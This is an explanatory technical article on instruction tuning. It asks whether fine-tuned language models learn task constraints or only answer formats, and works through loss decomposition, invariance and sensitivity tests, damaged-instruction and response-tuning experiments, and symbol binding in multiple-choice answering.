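# Instruction Tuning on Structured Tasks: Do Language Models Learn the Constraints or the Format?

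## Instruction tuning and the difference between a constraint and a surface pattern

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a language model on pairs of instructions and desired responses. It follows pretraining, which produces a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of ordinary text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because many pages that contain one question go on to list others. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a mismatch between next-token prediction and the goal of following instructions. Instruction tuning reduces the mismatch, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in the target responses.

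Many of those target responses have a fixed form, such as a letter, a label or a JSON object (a text format for named fields and their values). Fixed forms are easy to score, but a good score doesn't show how the model chose its answers. A model can pick the right letter because it works out which option is true or because it has absorbed regularities in how such prompts and answers look. The difference hardly matters while the prompts keep looking the same, but it matters a good deal once someone shuffles the options, asks for another layout, or poses a question whose listed answers are all wrong.

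### From a labelled dataset to a training example

An instruction-tuning example consists of an instruction, often an input, and a response. The instruction might be to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the input a question with four options, and the response "B". Developers usually create these examples by running an existing labeled dataset through a template, which is the fixed wording and layout shared by a task's examples.

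*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) treats templates as functions, one mapping a data record to the input text and another mapping it to the target text. In natural language inference, for example, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and each record holds a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. The input template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the target template turns the label into "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) or "no" (contradiction). Running one template over a whole dataset produces thousands of prompts that differ only in the premise and hypothesis, and thousands of responses that are each one of three words. Chat models often add special markers to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream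 Tasks* (Shi, 2025) describes.

Three projects from 2021 and 2022 show how instruction tuning developed. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by task type, wrote ten templates for each dataset, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on held-out clusters. Sanh and colleagues gathered templates from 36 contributors and tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) aimed for breadth, with 1,616 tasks, each with a full written definition and examples of correct and incorrect outputs. Their models had to write answers freely instead of ranking candidates. All three groups reported gains on tasks absent from the training data, but the reason for the gains was less clear. The leading explanation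 was that models learn to read prompts as instructions. Webson and Pavlick, and Logan and colleagues, had already challenged this explanation in separate papers, and Sanh and colleagues declined to take a side.

### What the loss measures

Write the prompt as $P$ and the response as a sequence of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The model, with weights $\theta$, assigns the response a probability that is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and on the response so far. The instruction-tuning loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

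$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}\right)$$

Over a whole dataset, Chatterjee and colleagues add up these sums and divide by the total number of response tokens. The pretraining loss has the same form but includes every token of the text. In instruction tuning, every term is conditioned on the prompt, but the prompt tokens contribute no terms of their own. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. The usual reasons for it are that a loss on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

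Masking the prompt is a convention, and some results count against it. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training responses were short, a small weight on the prompt tokens (0.01 to 0.5, where full weight is 1) improved results on multiple-choice benchmarks. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights on prompt and response across 525 tuned models, built from five base models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The standard loss did not give the best average score in any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. This is only limited evidence against it, because it was one of 35 weightings in each pairing and would often have won none of the fifteen by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that it did worse because full weight on the response may encourage a model to memorise response patterns.

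When the response is a single letter, the loss has one term, or two if the data include an end marker. If the target is "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss on that letter is −ln 0.9, about 0.105, whether the probability comes from knowledge of anatomy or from a habit of preferring the second option. Training adjusts the weights to make the target letters more probable. This weakens a habit that fits some examples but increases the loss on others, and does little to weaken one that fits nearly all of the training data.

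### Why a held-out test set is not enough

The output space of a task is the set of answers it allows, such as A to D, or "yes" and "no". A task constraint is a condition the answer must meet for the task to be done, for instance that the chosen option is true. A surface pattern is a regularity in the appearance of prompts and answers that predicts the target without expressing the task. Some surface patterns are harmless, such as every response being one capital letter, and a model that missed this one would get no marks. But if the question writers happened to make the right option the longest in most questions, a model could learn to pick the longest option instead of the true one.

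Let $y^*(x)$ be the correct response to prompt $x$, and $s(x)$ the response that a surface pattern predicts. Suppose the two agree on 95% of the prompts that a given template and set of question writers produce. The usual test set comes from the same template and writers, so a model that computes only $s$ will score about 95% on questions it has never seen. The held-out score rules out rote memory of individual questions, but we can't tell from it whether the model has learned $s$ or $y^*$, because the test contains hardly any prompts on which they differ.

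*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that held-out data in language processing often carry the same biases as the training data, so accuracy overstates how well a model will do in use. It borrows "metamorphic" tests from software engineering, which check how a program's outputs relate to one another when the inputs change and so need no labelled answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, while a directional expectation test makes one that should move the prediction in a known way. The paper applied both to BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions, which had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. Despite these accuracies, the models failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the time when the testers replaced a person's name with another in both questions, which should not have changed the prediction. When the testers replaced the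 name in only one question, so that the pair was no longer a duplicate, the failure rates rose to 35.1% and 30.1%.

Instruction-tuned models can also do much worse when the format changes. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, tuned a T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has long task definitions, and tested it on CrossFit, where the instructions are a few keywords. The model matched the reference answer 0.2% of the time, and 49.1% of the time after GPT-3.5 rewrote the test instructions in the training layout. Format doesn't account for all of that gain, because the training layout also includes worked examples, which themselves help a model. The format of the answer can matter as much as the format of the instruction. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*,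 trained Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-7B on the same content in four answer formats. In the most extreme case, training on an inference task raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in the trained format and by almost nothing in the other three. Most pairings of task and format showed a smaller gap.

### Invariance and sensitivity, stated exactly

Both kinds of test can be defined precisely for multiple-choice questions. Let the prompt contain a question $q$, option contents $c = (c_1, \dots, c_4)$ and labels $\ell = (\ell_1, \dots, \ell_4)$, and let $f(q, c, \ell)$ be the label the model returns. An invariance test leaves the task the same, so the model should choose the same content even when its label changes. Suppose the model first returns $\ell_i$, the label of $c_i$. If a tester shuffles the contents so that $c_i$ moves to position $\pi(i)$, the model should return $\ell_{\pi(i)}$.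 If the tester instead keeps the order and replaces the labels with a new set $\ell'$, the model should return $\ell'_i$.

A sensitivity test alters what the task requires. Let $Y(x)$ be the set of acceptable responses to prompt $x$, and let $e$ be an edit after which none of the old acceptable responses is acceptable any more:

$$Y(x) \cap Y(e(x)) = \varnothing$$

A model that was right before the edit must then give a different output, $f(e(x)) \neq f(x)$. The new output must also lie in $Y(e(x))$, since a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still satisfy the inequality.

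Both kinds of test are necessary. A model that always picks the longest option passes every reordering and relabelling test, because neither edit changes which option is longest. Only an edit that makes a different option correct or leaves no correct option will expose it. A model that changes its answer whenever anything in the prompt changes always satisfies the inequality but fails the invariance tests.

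### One question, four edits

Given the question "Which organ stores urine?" and the options A. Kidney, B. Bladder, C. Liver, D. Lung, two models could both answer B for different reasons. One might have learned the constraint that the chosen option must name the organ that stores urine, while the other might have learned a crude pattern from its training data, that questions like this one have the answer "B".

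| Edit | Options now shown | Kind of test | Model that learned the constraint | Model that learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A kidney, B bladder, C liver, D lung | Starting point | B | B |
| Reorder the options | A liver, B kidney, C lung, D bladder | Invariance | D | B, now the kidney |
| Replace letters with Roman numerals | I kidney, II bladder, III liver, IV lung | Invariance | II | B, which is not on the list |
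| Delete the correct option | A kidney, B liver, C lung | Sensitivity | Replies that no option is right, or names the bladder | B, now the liver |
| Ask without options | None | Invariance of content | "Bladder" | "B", with nothing for it to refer to |

Real models don't fit neatly into either column. A model that had learned to pick the second option, rather than the letter B, would answer II and pass the Roman-numeral row, but it would still fail the reordering and deletion rows. A model can also learn both a constraint and a pattern. It may correctly choose the bladder when the shuffle moves it to D, yet answer with a letter out of habit when the options have numerals. The deletion row is the hardest to interpret. If the instruction demands a single letter, a model that replies "A" may be following the format rule at the expense of accuracy, and the prompt does not specify which takes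 priority. The last row tests recall while the others test recognition, so on harder questions a failure there could simply mean that the model cannot produce the answer without seeing the options.

A single question is also weak evidence, because a model that guesses at random among four options gets both the original and the reordered version right one time in sixteen. Testers therefore apply each edit to many questions and report rates.

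Testers must also decide what counts as an answer. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the generated text is identical to a reference. Another method uses token probabilities instead of generated text, computing the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer and taking the highest. Constrained decoding lets the model generate text but blocks any token that would break the required format. In the table's Roman-numeral row, a stray "B" counts as an error under exact match. Under the other two methods the model cannot give a stray "B", so testers can neither see this habit nor measure format validity, the share of responses that lie in the output space. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) found that restricting T0 to the permitted labels raised its exact-match score on classification tasks from 34% to 51%.

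### An ability the base model already had

A third possibility is that the model had the ability before tuning began. A base model trained on a lot of text may well assign the highest probability to "bladder" as the next word after "urine collects in the". Tuning would then only need to teach it to reply with a letter. Such a model would fill in the constraint column of the table correctly, but instruction tuning would not have taught it the constraint.

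This idea has a name, the superficial alignment hypothesis: models acquire their knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches them which formats to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant view and cites, among other evidence, findings that SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens. The trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it can use the model:

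$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, some training data or a set of weight changes. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task needs was already in the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three base models tested (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B) scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which is probably too short to teach arithmetic, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%.

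Critics of the hypothesis reply that on many tasks performance keeps rising with far more tuning than a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues account for this by including the target performance in the definition, so that a task can be superficial at 70% and not at 95%. That seems right, though it means conceding part of the critics' argument. It also makes the third possibility a matter of degree, which can vary by task.

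It also doesn't rule out surface patterns. A model might learn anatomy during pretraining and become rigid about letters during tuning. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes a similar combination in open-ended answers. Instruction-tuned models lost about half of their factual claims when the surface form of the answer was constrained, but they could produce full answers within the same constraints with a two-pass procedure. The paper attributes the apparent helpfulness of such models partly to a narrow set of response templates.

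Measuring what tuning contributed requires testing the base model on the same edits as the tuned one. This is difficult because a base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the expected form. Gan and colleagues found that changing only the answer format could move an untuned model's accuracy by up to 70 points. Length limits also distort the comparison. On GSM8K, the untuned Qwen3.5-4B scored 19.5% when they cut it off after 192 tokens and 78.0% when they allowed 768. The fine-tuned version, which answered briefly at both limits, scored 19.5% at the longer one.

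## What training on labelled tasks teaches when the instructions are changed or removed

To give the right letter on a multiple-choice question, a model must put its probability on the permitted letters instead of on other text, and it must favour the right letter among them. The loss splits along the same line. Let $V$ be the output space, here the letters A to D, and let $y$ be the target letter. Because $y$ lies in $V$, its probability is a product of two factors, and its loss is a sum:

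$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid P) = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(V \mid P)}_{\text{form}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(-\log p_\theta(y \mid P, V)\right)}_{\text{choice}}$$

Suppose an untuned model gives the four answer letters 10% of its probability, split evenly. The target letter then has a probability of 2.5% and a loss of 3.69, of which 2.30 is form (answering with one of the four letters) and 1.39 is choice (picking the right one). If the model learns to answer with one of the letters but still guesses which, it removes 62% of the loss without using the question.

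Form also tends to come first. Every example in the dataset lowers the form term in the same way, by making letters more probable and other text less so. The choice term pulls towards B on one question and towards D on the next, and these pulls largely cancel unless the model finds something in the questions that separates them. (If the answer key holds more Bs than Ds, a slight bias towards B will lower the loss too.)

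In longer templated responses, format makes up an even larger share of the tokens. If every response reads "The correct answer is B.", and each word and the full stop count as one token, five of the six tokens are the same in every example. A model that reproduces the sentence perfectly but guesses the letter from four options has an average loss of 0.23 per token, the same as if it gave every correct token a probability of about 79%. Its accuracy is only 25%, although its loss looks like that of a well-trained model.

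### Moving the training signal onto the answer

An obvious remedy is to exclude the predictable tokens from the loss. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) tried this on responses with a chain of reasoning and a short final answer, each enclosed in markers. They tuned five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families on four datasets, including two of mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice science questions (OpenBookQA). When the loss covered only the answer tokens, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.8% accuracy, up from 67.2% under standard SFT, but none of its responses had the required markers in place. Accuracy could still rise because the researchers extracted the answer from whatever the model wrote and had another model compare it with the reference.

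Shi and colleagues propose SFTKey, which trains on the whole response and then on the answer alone. With it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.7% accuracy and 96.3% format validity. Their reported overall gain of about 5% is harder to interpret, because it comes from a composite score that weights accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, and because the second stage adds training. On OpenBookQA, the dataset closest to single-letter answering, SFTKey was more accurate than standard SFT for two of the five models, equal for one and less accurate for the other two.

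Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, went further and removed the letter. They tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For each option $k$ they joined the question and the option into one text, ran the model over it, and multiplied the model's final internal state $h_k$ by a learned vector $w$ to get a score, $z_k = w^\top h_k$. Training raised the score of the right option relative to the others:

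$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k)}$$

With a classification head, the model has no format to learn, so only the choice term is left in the loss. At 0.6 billion parameters, the head gained 2.2 to 3.1 points over ordinary letter training on four of the five benchmarks and nothing on the fifth. At 4 and 8 billion, there was no significant difference on any of them. The gains should have been far larger if learning the format were holding letter training back. So with thousands of training examples and a model of moderate size, the format seems to get learned and then stop affecting the results.

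Training a model to give only the letter of the correct answer can also teach it more than training it on the answer's text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short description, Qwen3-1.7B reached 89.3% after letter training and only 66.8% after training on the text of the correct endings. The correct endings contain many more tokens, but training on them never showed the model a wrong ending for comparison. The skill remained tied to the layout, however. When Sood and Savelka scored each ending by its probability instead, using their letter-trained 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 93.9% to 68.3%. Untuned Qwen3 models also do poorly under that kind of scoring, so the drop doesn't prove that letter training taught only a format-specific trick.

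### Training on damaged instructions

Kung and Peng damaged the instructions in prompts to test whether tuned models follow them. They tuned T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks from Natural Instructions v2 (also called Super-NaturalInstructions) and evaluated it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and a new input.

Each task definition had three versions. The original was the full human-written text. The simplified version kept only the output space, which is the list of possible labels. For example, one task's original definition describes a short story with two possible middles, and the model must pick the middle that makes the story implausible. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." Tasks with free-form answers have no labels to list, so their simplified definitions were blank. The empty version left the definition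 blank for every task.

Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models trained and tested with the originals, on both classification and free-form tasks. A 3-billion-parameter T0 gave a similar result, scoring 60.7 overall with simplified prompts and 61.9 with full ones. Full definitions had a small lead on classification when Kung and Peng scored answers by Rouge-L, which gives partial credit for words from the reference answer that appear in the right order. Some of that lead came from a preference for a repeated word, which the full definitions had apparently taught. In one seven-label task, 94% of the correct answers belong to a class called REFERENCE, a word that occurs eight times in the full definition. Models trained with full definitions predicted this class 55% of the time and models trained with simplified ones 4%, though neither got any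 answer in the class exactly right.

A separate experiment replaced the correct worked examples with "delusive" ones, whose outputs were of the right kind but wrong for their inputs, and kept the target responses correct. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained with delusive examples did about as well as models trained with correct ones. At 200 instances, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better. But delusive examples at test time hurt every model, including the one trained on them. The worst-hit tasks were mostly analogies, such as completing "soda : can. water : ?". The models evidently used the relation between an example's input and output, even where training had given them no reason to, and they may well have learned to do so in pretraining.

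In the best-known result, training on one instance per task raised T5-large's format validity on classification tasks from 27% to 97%, and its exact-match score from 12.78% to 43%. Choosing at random from the permitted labels scores about the same, 42.6%, so the 30-point gain in exact match doesn't show that the model had become better at following instructions beyond answering with a permitted label.

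Kung and Peng later added two larger models. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, scored 4.4% on the classification tasks before tuning, 59.2% after tuning with the original definitions and 56.6% after tuning with simplified ones. Both tuned scores are well above guessing, so this model had learned more than the output space. Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 machine-generated instructions, was tested without further training. When simplified definitions replaced the originals, its score fell by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 Rouge-L points on free-form tasks.

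### Separating valid answers from correct ones

An answer outside the output space can't be correct, so accuracy equals format validity multiplied by accuracy among the valid answers. The last column below shows accuracy among the valid answers, which is the published accuracy divided by the published format validity.

| Model on classification tasks | Format validity | Exact match | Accuracy among valid answers |
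|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, untuned | 27% | 12.78% | about 47% |
| T5-large, one instance per task | 97% | 43% | about 44% |
| T0, free generation | 64.61% | 34.03% | about 53% |
| T0, constrained decoding | 100% | 51.31% | 51% |
| Random choice of a permitted label | 100% | 42.65% | 43% |

On these figures, the first round of tuning did not make T5-large's valid answers more accurate. The rise in validity added 33 points to exact match, and a slight fall in accuracy among valid answers took away 3. With 200 instances per task, exact match reached 52%. Since validity can't exceed 100%, at least 52% of the valid answers must have been correct. T5-large therefore did learn something about the tasks, but it needed more data for this than it did to learn the format.

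T0's weakness was instead its formatting. In free generation it scored below the guesser, but its valid answers were correct more than half the time. If constrained decoding left those answers unchanged, about 49% of the previously invalid responses became correct once T0 had to choose a permitted label. T0 was better than T5-large at choosing the right label, but its exact-match score in free generation did not show this.

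These divisions are rough, because the published figures are averages over many tasks, and a ratio of averages can mislead. For example, a model might only guess on two tasks, one with two labels and one with four. Before tuning, its answers are valid 50% of the time on the two-label task and 4% of the time on the four-label task. Average validity is 27% and average accuracy is 13%, so accuracy among valid answers is 48%, close to the figure for the untuned T5-large. After tuning, validity is 97% on both tasks, and the same guesser's accuracy among valid answers falls to about 38%, because the harder task now counts as much as the easier one. A model whose ratio stays near 45% through such a change has improved. Only task-by-task figures would show whether something like this happened to T5-large.

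### What the definition experiment leaves open

Kung and Peng suggest that models may use only the information about the output space during instruction tuning. But they tested each model with the same kind of definition it was trained on, so their comparison shows that a model can reach a given score without full definitions, not that a model trained with full definitions ignores them. Testing that would require training on full definitions and altering them only at test time. The Alpaca comparison comes closest to this, and the score fell, by nearly 10 points on free-form tasks.

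The prompts with simplified definitions still contained worked examples, two for T5-large and one for the 7-billion-parameter models. Two solved cases of the story task give a fair idea of what the labels 1 and 2 stand for, so the experiment removed one description of the task but left another in the prompt.

It also seems wrong to count everything a model learns from the list of permitted labels as superficial. The list is part of the task constraint, because a model that replies "maybe" where only 1 and 2 are allowed has not done the task. Labels often have a meaning too, and a list such as "entailment, neutral, contradiction" comes close to naming the task.

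In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the sentences of every definition in the same dataset into eight kinds, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what each label means. They then deleted one or more kinds, retrained the models and tested them on held-out tasks with the same deletions. For T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, the Rouge-L score on classification tasks was 70.8 with full definitions and 55.6 with none. Deleting all information about labels lowered the score to 55.3, so the rest of the definition gave no improvement without it. Deleting only the label lists gave 60.5, and deleting only the explanations of labels gave 61.3. Deleting the descriptions of the input lowered the score less, to 64.9.

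The explanations of labels matter most here, because they describe what the task requires and Kung and Peng's simplified definitions left them out. Yin and colleagues found that the effect of deleting label information depends on whether a task's labels also occur in the training tasks. With familiar labels, deleting the list of labels changed nothing, while deleting the explanations lowered the score by 13.2 points. With unfamiliar labels, deleting the list lowered it by 15.9 points and deleting the explanations by 6.1. This makes sense if the list supplies the allowed words and the explanations supply their meaning in the task. "Yes" can mean that one sentence follows from another in one task and that a review is positive in the next, so a model that learned to use the word in training still needs the explanation to determine its meaning.

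Model size may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Deleting the explanations lowered the score of T5-large, the model Kung and Peng used, by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.5 for T5-XL. But LLaMA-7B is larger than either and lost only 2.6 points of exact match when trained with simplified definitions, so the test tasks and the worked examples probably matter too.

Models didn't need full prose definitions in either study. When Yin and colleagues replaced each definition with a form that gave the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels, T5-XL scored 73.4, slightly more than with the original text. They also tested models trained on full definitions with shortened ones. An algorithm deleted one phrase at a time, keeping a deletion if the score on a set of labelled examples did not fall. This cut T5-XL's definitions to 41% of their length, while its score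 on fresh examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. Across the models, the algorithm kept 80% of the label explanations but only about half of the text that states the action to perform. A model trained on definitions therefore uses them selectively, and often doesn't need the text that states the action.

A harder test would use an instruction that conflicts with the task the input suggests, such as telling the model to give a wrong answer on purpose. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions evaluations mainly measured whether models could perform new tasks, not whether an instruction could override a familiar one. Ordinary questions rarely show the difference, because the input alone often makes the task obvious.

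### Training on responses alone

Kung and Peng reduced the instructions to a list of labels. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed them completely. Their method, response tuning, trains the model on responses with an empty string in place of each instruction, so the training data don't show which response belongs to which instruction.

They tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the 1,030 examples of LIMA, a small curated instruction dataset, once with the instructions and once on the responses alone (response tuning). A judge model then compared answers to a range of user requests. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned counterpart, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the untuned model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Some responses begin by restating the request, which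 could have taught the models to map instructions to responses, but OLMo-7B's win rate was still 43.3% after most of the restatements were removed.

Hewitt and colleagues explain this with a property they call response ranking. Take two instructions at random, each with its own good response. The property holds if the model gives the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the other one:

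$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

Untuned Llama-2-7B ranked the matching response above the other one in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave both responses a lower probability than other continuations, such as a further list of instructions. Response tuning raises the probability of response-like text in general, and the existing ranking then favours the response that fits the instruction. Tuning therefore reduces the form term of the loss at the start of this section, after pretraining has already removed much of the choice term.

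Response ranking with random pairs can't show whether a model distinguishes a response that meets every condition of a request from one that misses a condition. If the request is for a recipe, for example, a model can tell a tiramisu recipe from a paragraph on tax law by recognising little more than the topic.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) supply some of that evidence in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They independently ran response tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, with three datasets, and also found answers close in quality to those of instruction-tuned models. They then used InFoBench, which breaks each request into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning, while Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%, respectively.

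In one of their examples, the models were asked for five questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The instruction-tuned model did this. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions and keywords, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Someone judging helpfulness might hardly notice the difference, but a program that had to read the output would fail. Pairing instructions with responses seems to teach models to attend to this kind of requirement, where the format is itself the constraint.

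Response tuning can also teach a model when to refuse. An and colleagues added refusals to the training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The tuned models refused unsafe requests at rates close to those of models trained on both the requests and the refusals, although they needed more examples. The refusals explained which policy applied, so the training data still described the kind of request to refuse.

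None of this applies directly to single-letter answers. A response-tuning dataset for multiple-choice questions would be a list of letters, and a model trained on it could learn only that answers are letters and how often each occurs. Its accuracy would then depend on its existing ability to match letters to options.

### Tuning on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model what good responses look like. Hewitt and colleagues next removed that too, by tuning models on a single task whose responses would be wrong for almost any other request. For example, one dataset contained 571 poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title, and another contained 1,000 chess games. They gave the resulting models the same general requests as before and compared the answers with those of LIMA-tuned models.

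| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. Only the chess-trained models kept to their training format, replying to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because chess games nearly always open with one of a few sequences, so the model becomes very confident about how a response starts.

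A win rate of 23% is still far from parity, and the baseline is a 7-billion-parameter model with a thousand training examples, not a modern assistant. But the gain over the untuned model is large, and it rules out the simple explanation that tuning works by teaching the distribution of good answers. Training on poetry also did not teach the model a general rule that responses must be poems. The mathematics-trained model closely followed the style of its training data on requests that resembled the training problems. On most other requests, it answered normally but still ended with four hash marks and a number, as the training solutions do.

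Hewitt and colleagues tested how small a change could be enough by writing one by hand. They multiplied Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities by those of a small model whose three rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repeated tokens, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens by the same amount at every step. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrow tuning of that model. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10% and 16%. No rule depends on the content of the instruction, so any relevance in the answers must have come from the base model.

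### How much of the ability was there before

These experiments are among the best evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarize the earlier evidence, which showed that a base model can adapt to a task with few examples, with changes to few of its parameters, or with only a good prompt. Response tuning also shows that the examples don't need to contain the mapping from instruction to answer.

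The hypothesis looks weaker when Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the program length needed for the best score they could get from each model. For the pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, performance on GSM8K levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's weights at 16-bit precision, so the program could simply contain a retrained copy of the model, and saying the performance was "already there" explains very little. Pretrained Olmo3 7B levelled off at around 625 kilobytes, which fits the hypothesis much better. After full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to either model's performance, though both models had seen GSM8K training data by then. All these lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

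The effect of training on letter answers also varies between tasks. Sood and Savelka measured their Qwen3 models before fine-tuning by comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters, so invalidly formatted answers could not lower the scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% before letter training and 92.5% after it. On HellaSwag, the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 59.4% to 89.3%. The larger model seems to have been able to answer the science questions before letter training, although these Qwen3 models had already been post-trained and so are not base models. Learning to reply with a letter can't explain the 30-point gain on HellaSwag. The gain may reflect better use of the options, better judgement of endings, or regularities in how the wrong endings were produced, which the model had ample chance to learn from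 39,905 training examples. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Tuning can also interfere with what a model learned in pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the information models represent about a text with the information they use to answer a question about it. In some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less information was available at the point of answering after post-training. The change involved weights in the early layers and made the models' judgements worse, so it went well beyond output format. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for the representation of the text but not for the model as a whole. If this is right, a tuned model may fail to give a correct answer that its base model could have given, even though it still represents the relevant information.

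Most of the evidence on altered and missing instructions is old by the standards of the field. Kung and Peng tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and the response-tuning studies went up to 9 billion, all with models from 2024 or earlier. An and colleagues come closest to replicating Hewitt and colleagues, and reruns of either design on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, though some may exist. A rerun would also be harder to interpret because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining. They included OLMo-7B because its developers had not done so deliberately. If a newer base model follows instructions after response tuning, it may have learned to do so from ordinary web text or from instruction data added to its pretraining.

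## How a model connects an answer letter to the option it stands for

A model that answers "B" because B is right has to judge the contents of the options, find the label of the one it prefers, and output that label. The second step is called symbol binding, and a model can fail only at this step. For example, a model asked which organ stores urine might rate "bladder" well above "kidney" but be unable to turn that preference into a letter. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount an early example from Robinson and colleagues, in which GPT-3 gave A the highest probability in both orderings of the same options.

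In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla 7B reached 32% when scored by the text of the right option but only 26%, about chance, when scored by its letter. Chinchilla 70B reached 65% by text and 68% by letter. The researchers also wrote questions that need no knowledge, where the model only has to pick the option that repeats a given token. Of the three sizes tested, only Chinchilla 70B beat guessing. The smaller models had a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, the same as if they had given each of the four letters equal probability. In the previous section's terms, the form part of their loss was gone but all of the choice part remained, even though the answer was in the prompt.

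Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard. Much smaller models can now do the task, which is consistent with this explanation.

### From the chosen content to its label

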